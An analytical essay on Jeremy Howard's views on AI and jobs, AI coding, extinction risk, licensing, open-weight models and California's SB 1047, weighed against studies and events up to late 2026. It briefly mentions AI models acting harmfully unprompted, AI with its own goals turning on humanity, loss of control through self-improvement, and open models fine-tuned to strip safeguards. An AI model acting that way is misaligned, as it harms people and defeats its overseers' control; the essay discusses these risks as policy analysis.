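Radiology should have been one of the first professions to shrink, because so much of it is looking at pictures. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), Rachel Thomas, who is Howard's wife and co-founded fast.ai with him, counts this among the failed predictions of AI's leading figures.

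The profession has grown instead. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since Hinton's remark, to more than 400. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research body linked to the American College of Radiology, counted about 37,500 radiologists treating US Medicare patients in 2023. It projected a rise of around a quarter by 2055 even if the number of training places stayed the same. Software now helps with many scans, but doctors order more scans every year. Radiologists also advise colleagues, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for the reading.

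Howard's account of Enlitic in the 2026 interview fits this pattern. The company's software identified possible nodules in lung CT scans, leaving the radiologist free to decide whether they were malignant and what to do about them. People had worried that this would make radiologists worse at their work. Howard looked into earlier cases, such as fly-by-wire aircraft controls and anti-lock brakes, and concluded that experts get better when a machine can reliably take over a whole part of a task, because they can concentrate on the rest.

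He said that Enlitic had seen this happen, but he gave no figures. Newer evidence from another branch of medicine is less encouraging. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before they began using AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the fall.

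### AI coding and the loss of skill

Programming is now the hardest test of Howard's 2014 argument, because it is almost entirely reading and writing. In the 2026 interview he took a position he might have found complacent in 2014. He said a language model typed perhaps 90 percent of his code but had not made him much more productive, "because that was never the slow bit". The slow part is software engineering, which means deciding what pieces a program needs, how each should behave and how they fit together. He thought AI was good at coding but bad at engineering, and that it might always stay bad at it.

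When Scarfe guessed that AI made him 50 times as productive on his own projects, Howard replied that nobody was producing 50 times as much good software. His company, Answer.AI, had just studied what people ship and found only a "tiny uptick". Howard compared AI coding to a slot machine, an idea he took from Thomas, because careful prompting gives an illusion of control and an occasional win keeps the player going. He also said that Fred Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986) predicted a gain of at most 30 percent from new programming tools. Brooks made a weaker claim, doubting that any single development would bring a tenfold gain within ten years.

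One of Howard's own examples supports the opposite view. A component his products depended on, more than 5,000 lines long, kept crashing after an update, and he could not work out why. He spent two weeks moving between two OpenAI models and ended up with what he believed was the only version that worked correctly. He called the experience tiring and stressful, and he did not know whether to stake his company on code that nobody understood. That worry is sensible, but the models had done difficult work that he had been unable to do himself. Howard also has a commercial interest here, because Answer.AI sells Solveit, a product for people who want to build software with AI in small steps they fully understand.

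The best-known experiment that supports him is already old. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, but they were 19 percent slower. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

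Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Howard would answer that code is not the same as useful software, and Google DeepMind's experience partly supports him. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code without significantly speeding up its progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of changes.

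His stronger claim, that language models cannot design anything really new, looks much weaker nine months later. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a solution to a decades-old problem, a linear-time method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month that the three credited AI with generating the main ideas. Designing an algorithm goes well beyond copying, though it is different from maintaining a large program for years.

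Howard's claims about skill are better supported. In a randomised trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published for Anthropic in January 2026, 52 programmers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code.

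Howard thought that complete beginners and veterans like himself gained most from AI coding. He worried about people with roughly 2 to 20 years' experience, because he did not know how they could become experts without writing a lot of code themselves. He wondered whether new developers should write everything by hand for their first five years, as children learn arithmetic before using calculators. Employers would then have to keep paying beginners to write code that a machine could write faster, and the payroll data suggest that many are already unwilling to do so.

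## Howard's later case against making extinction the priority

Howard's main response to his own warning was to teach deep learning to as many people as possible. In *What on earth is going on with AI?*, he recalls that he and Rachel Thomas, who has a doctorate in mathematics, wanted to bring about the wonderful outcomes described in his talk and avoid the terrible ones. They thought the best way was to help people from many backgrounds use the technology. They founded fast.ai in 2016 with their own money, accepted no grants, and gave away their courses and software.

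The launch announcement includes only the hopes. In *Launching fast.ai*, Howard (2016) linked to the talk and repeated its estimate that training enough doctors would take 300 years. He now said deep learning could bring modern diagnosis to four billion people within 5 to 10 years. He did not mention jobs. The fears may have mattered less to him in 2016 than he later remembered, although a launch announcement is an unlikely place to air them.

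His work at fast.ai also helps to explain his later views on regulation. While preparing a course, he trained a language model on Wikipedia overnight, using one gaming graphics card. He then fine-tuned it, continuing its training briefly on a small set of film reviews. It classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable more accurately than any published system. He said in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* that one person has to train a really big model once, and then everyone else can fine-tune it. But they can do so freely only if they have its weights, the numbers that training produces.

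Howard's published articles are a safer guide to his opinions than his essay on GPT-4, an undated draft, only parts of which are good evidence of what he thinks. The account of his life is his own. But after GPT-4 left him uneasy, he interviewed 54 experts over two months and then sketched chapters that deliberately argue opposite sides. One chapter consists of notes by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and makes the case that centralising AI models makes them more dangerous. The next presents the argument that centralising them is essential for safety. Another explains how an AI system with its own goals might turn on humanity, and is followed by two replies.

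### The reply to the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan accepted that recent advances might have made such a catastrophe more likely, but denied that preventing it should take priority over addressing other AI risks.

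They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. The draft essay illustrates this with chess. For years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, people working with chess programs could beat the best programs playing alone. But that period ended, and a person now adds little or nothing to a top chess program. The example therefore also shows a weakness in the argument, since rogue AI could follow soon afterwards even if people become dangerous first.

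Lazar and colleagues also thought other harms were more urgent. AI was already hurting particular groups, and it was sure to increase inequality and give governments and companies more power over individuals. They argued that if the signatories really believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should shut their data centres and hand everything to governments. Since the companies had not done so, most signatories probably thought the danger was some way off. The industry leaders who had signed were also asking for rules that would "further cement their power".

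Critics have an answer to each of these points:

- **Importance.** Extinction is permanent, while societies can recover from inequality or an abuse of power. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths.
- **Urgency.** The right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. Several signatories expected human-level AI within a couple of decades, and the problem might be hard enough to need all of that time.
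- **Shutting down.** A company that stopped alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival, so governments would have to act together.
- **Self-interest.** Academic signatories such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had little to gain. Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and some company founders had worried about the danger long before they had products to sell.

The answers about urgency and shutting down are convincing. The answer about importance assumes that lesser disasters are temporary, which may not be true of a dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone. The answer about self-interest misses part of the objection, since sincere people can still ask for rules that favour them.

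The article still called for precautions against future risks. It also raised the question of whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted "god-like" AI built at all, which challenges the companies more than a licensing scheme would.

### Licensing and the concentration of power

Six weeks later Howard set out his fullest argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay he developed with the entrepreneur Eric Ries. It began as a review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy proposal by researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They focused on highly capable foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. They argued that such models might develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that users might get round the safeguards, and that copies might spread quickly.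 They proposed safety standards, reports to regulators and enforcement, possibly including licences to release or even develop the most powerful models.

Howard argued that the rules would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI soon reached a limit, but could be disastrous if it became the most powerful technology in history. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never help a criminal. A rule that demands such a guarantee would therefore keep the model itself out of public hands and leave people with a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The organisations with the full model could modify it, study its workings and use it to build better ones. In time they might become more powerful than any state. Howard feared that people who love power would fight to control these organisations, and that society might not survive the result.

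He also doubted that the rules would keep dangerous models from dangerous people. Large companies and governments could afford the $100 million or so that he thought GPT-4 had cost to train, and others could steal a model's weights or bribe someone for them. The leak of Meta's LLaMA supports his doubt. Meta had given the weights only to approved researchers, but Anderljung and colleagues record that users posted them online within about a week of the model's announcement. His prediction is therefore more complicated than rule by a few companies, because criminals and foreign governments would also have full models. Only people who obeyed the law and lacked $100 million would go without them.

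Howard said in a footnote that he had not seen this problem of power mentioned anywhere. Yet the published proposal acknowledges that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies. It recommends powers to stop those companies abusing their position and public support for wide access to low-risk systems. Howard had worked from pre-release versions, which may not have included the passage. The passage is also brief for a problem that he thought could destroy society.

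His own evidence also suggests that defeating licensing would not be enough. He pointed out that Google had more data than anyone else, made its own chips and ran its own data centres. Google would keep those advantages without licensing, and publishing a model's weights does not give the public the computers needed to run it at scale.

Instead of licensing, Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI. Governments would punish those who used it to do harm, require checks in high-risk fields such as medicine, and make operators disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure. If desktop DNA printers could make dangerous pathogens, securing the printers would be a smaller and less intrusive job than controlling all the world's computers. He also wanted powerful models to be open, so that outside experts could find flaws in them and use the models to build defences. He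 compared this to the Enlightenment idea of trusting ordinary people with education and the vote.

Anderljung and colleagues had argued that rules for particular industries would miss some of the most serious risks, because criminals and hostile states do not behave like regulated companies. Howard answered that a model only calculates numbers and cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. That is true, but it leaves open when the law should apply, because if the user is someone the law cannot control, the model's release may be the last chance to prevent the harm.

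### Models that nobody can recall

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can withdraw every copy or make every user install a correction. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which also counts thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The developer of an open model usually cannot find out that someone is abusing it, whereas a company running a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off a user.

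This is a serious problem for Howard because it follows from one of his own principles. He argued that regulators should keep their options open and avoid choices they could not reverse. Publishing an open model is such a choice, since a company can never take it back, whereas it can publish a closed model later. Howard could reply that regulations are hard to undo as well, and he gave leaded petrol as an example of a bad solution that survived for decades because it was profitable, but a parliament can at least repeal a law.

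According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), running and fine-tuning today's largest open models takes resources and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. The need for resources and expertise also weakens Howard's hope that ordinary people could use these models for defence.

Much depends on whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. With software, someone who finds a flaw can help to fix it for everybody. A new pathogen could spread much faster than anyone could make and distribute a vaccine. In comparing AI with education and the vote, Howard assumes that it is more like the first case, and he never said what policy he would want if a particular model turned out to be more like the second. In their notes in the draft, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a sensible compromise for software, in which developers would hold back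 a new open model for about 90 days and use it to find and report security flaws.

### Developer liability and the California bill

In 2024 Howard opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test whether the models could help cause mass harm and, if so, to take reasonable precautions. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) objected to making developers liable for what others did with a general-purpose tool. The maker of a word processor, for example, cannot ensure that nobody will misuse it. If the law held toolmakers responsible for misuse, he argued, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make such tools.

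His comparison leaves out negligence, though in *Dislightenment* he had accepted that toolmakers could be liable if they were negligent or clearly contributed to the harm. The disagreement is therefore about what counts as negligence, for example whether a developer is negligent if it releases a model after its own tests show that the model could help someone make a weapon.

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) made a more technical case two months later. Howard distinguished releasing a model, which means giving others its weights and code, from deploying it in a working system. He wanted the law to cover only deployment, including deployment inside the company that made the model. His example was Qwen 2, a Chinese model that gave the Chinese government's line on Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original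 training time, after which it gave quite different answers. Howard concluded that nobody can certify an open model as safe before release, because anyone can change how it behaves afterwards. Opponents of open release can use the same example to argue against him, since it suggests that removing a model's safeguards is cheap and easy.

Some critics said the bill would in effect ban open models by requiring the ability to shut a model down. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* pointed out that this requirement applied only to copies the company still held. That answers the shutdown objection but not Howard's point about fine-tuning. Howard learned from a California legislative committee that the bill's definition of AI had originally been meant for whole systems, as he was recommending, which suggests his close reading was worthwhile. The governor vetoed the bill that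 September, and the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an AI education company, welcomed the veto as *a victory for innovation and open source*.

### The 2026 interview

About 77 minutes into the March 2026 interview, Tim Scarfe asked Howard whether people should worry about extinction. Howard said his side had "probably won" the 2023 argument. He thought events had shown that the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, was wrong "at many levels". He compared defenders of that work to a doomsday cult, whose prophecy nobody can refute until the cult names a date and the date passes.

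Asking for testable predictions is fair, but Howard's own warning about power has no date either. A missed date also does not prove the underlying concern wrong. Howard's forecast for 2019 missed, yet he still thinks he was right about where the technology was heading.

Howard then restated his position. He did not want to debate whether AI would become extremely powerful, because he said everyone was guessing. But he argued that even if it did, society should not leave it in the hands of one company or government, and he asked whether people would want only Elon Musk or only Donald Trump to have it. Among the risks of current AI, he worried most that people would stop developing their own abilities.

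The "even if" argument is effective against anyone who wants to put a single institution in charge. It does not answer the fear of extinction, because it assumes that an immensely powerful AI will still obey whoever holds it. If nobody can control such a system, sharing it widely only means that more people could lose control of it. Howard's best reply is that many independent AI systems could help contain one that went wrong, but he has not shown that they could do so in time.

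### The feedback loop in 2014 and 2023

*Dislightenment* (2023) revisits the feedback loop from the end of the 2014 talk, with examples such as Google's use of AI to design neural networks. In the talk, the loop meant change that "never settles down", leaving workers no stable period in which to adapt. The later concern was that a company with the best model could use it to stay ahead until nobody else could compete.

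Other writers argue from the feedback loop that AI poses an extinction risk. The draft essay illustrates their reasoning with a calculation. If AI's capability doubled every year, it would grow more than 60,000-fold in 16 years, and the seventeenth year would add as much as all the years before it. Progress could be faster still once AI surpassed the best human researchers. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into two years. Shortages of chips, electricity and time for experiments would prevent this in practice, but even a much slower acceleration could leave people too little time to notice and correct a system with harmful goals.

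On a sympathetic reading, Howard has been consistent. In 2014 and 2023 he was mainly concerned with what AI would do to society, first through lost jobs and then through concentrated power. Founding fast.ai and defending open models both follow from his belief that more people should share in the technology. In June 2026 he applied that belief even to AI that improves itself. In a Twitter thread quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he said he would rather "open it up and democratize it" than slow it down. He added that if the company with the best model wants a slowdown, it should stop its own staff from using that model for frontier research.

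A more critical reading is that Howard does not address the most serious implication of a premise he accepts. He believes that AI can speed up its own development and that there may be no limit in sight, yet he considers only what this would do for the people in charge. The draft shows that he knew the argument about losing control and could state it clearly, so he did not simply overlook it.

The sympathetic reading explains Howard's choices better, but the critical one identifies a real gap in his reasoning. Concern about concentrated power is a good reason to reject some safety policies, but it does not make loss of control less likely.

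### The claims of 2023 in the light of 2026

In 2014 Howard urged people to start thinking about the problem "right now". In *Dislightenment* he wrote "We have time", although he also expected "increasingly fast cycles" of development over the coming months and years. The two positions are compatible if he meant that people should prepare at once but legislate slowly.

He supported the claim with a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK, who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent. They defined it roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as people can, which is a very high bar. AI could become very dangerous well before it meets that bar, so their forecast is of limited reassurance even if it is correct.

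Progress since then has made "We have time" look less safe. In November 2026 METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. Many forecasters still expect the broadest abilities to take decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. But Howard wrote in the draft that time does not solve problems unless people use it, citing the lack of preparation for COVID as an example.

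The concentration of power Howard feared has not happened in the form he described. The United States did not introduce licensing, and open models have stayed close behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months. The companies' natural advantages have therefore not yet shut everyone else out, though this doesn't show what licensing would have done.

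The prediction that people would misuse AI before AI went rogue has held up better. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some attackers were using cheap open models, which is a drawback of the openness Howard supports. The agency also said good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen, which supports his emphasis on defence.

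But the interval between the two dangers may be short. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that AI models had also acted harmfully without anyone asking them to. Howard's 2024 proposal could have covered such cases, because he counted a model as deployed once its developer connected it to outside systems, even during testing. Regulating deployment in that sense would mean inspecting what AI companies do with their models before the public can use them. That is much closer to what Anderljung and colleagues wanted than Howard's attack on their paper suggests.
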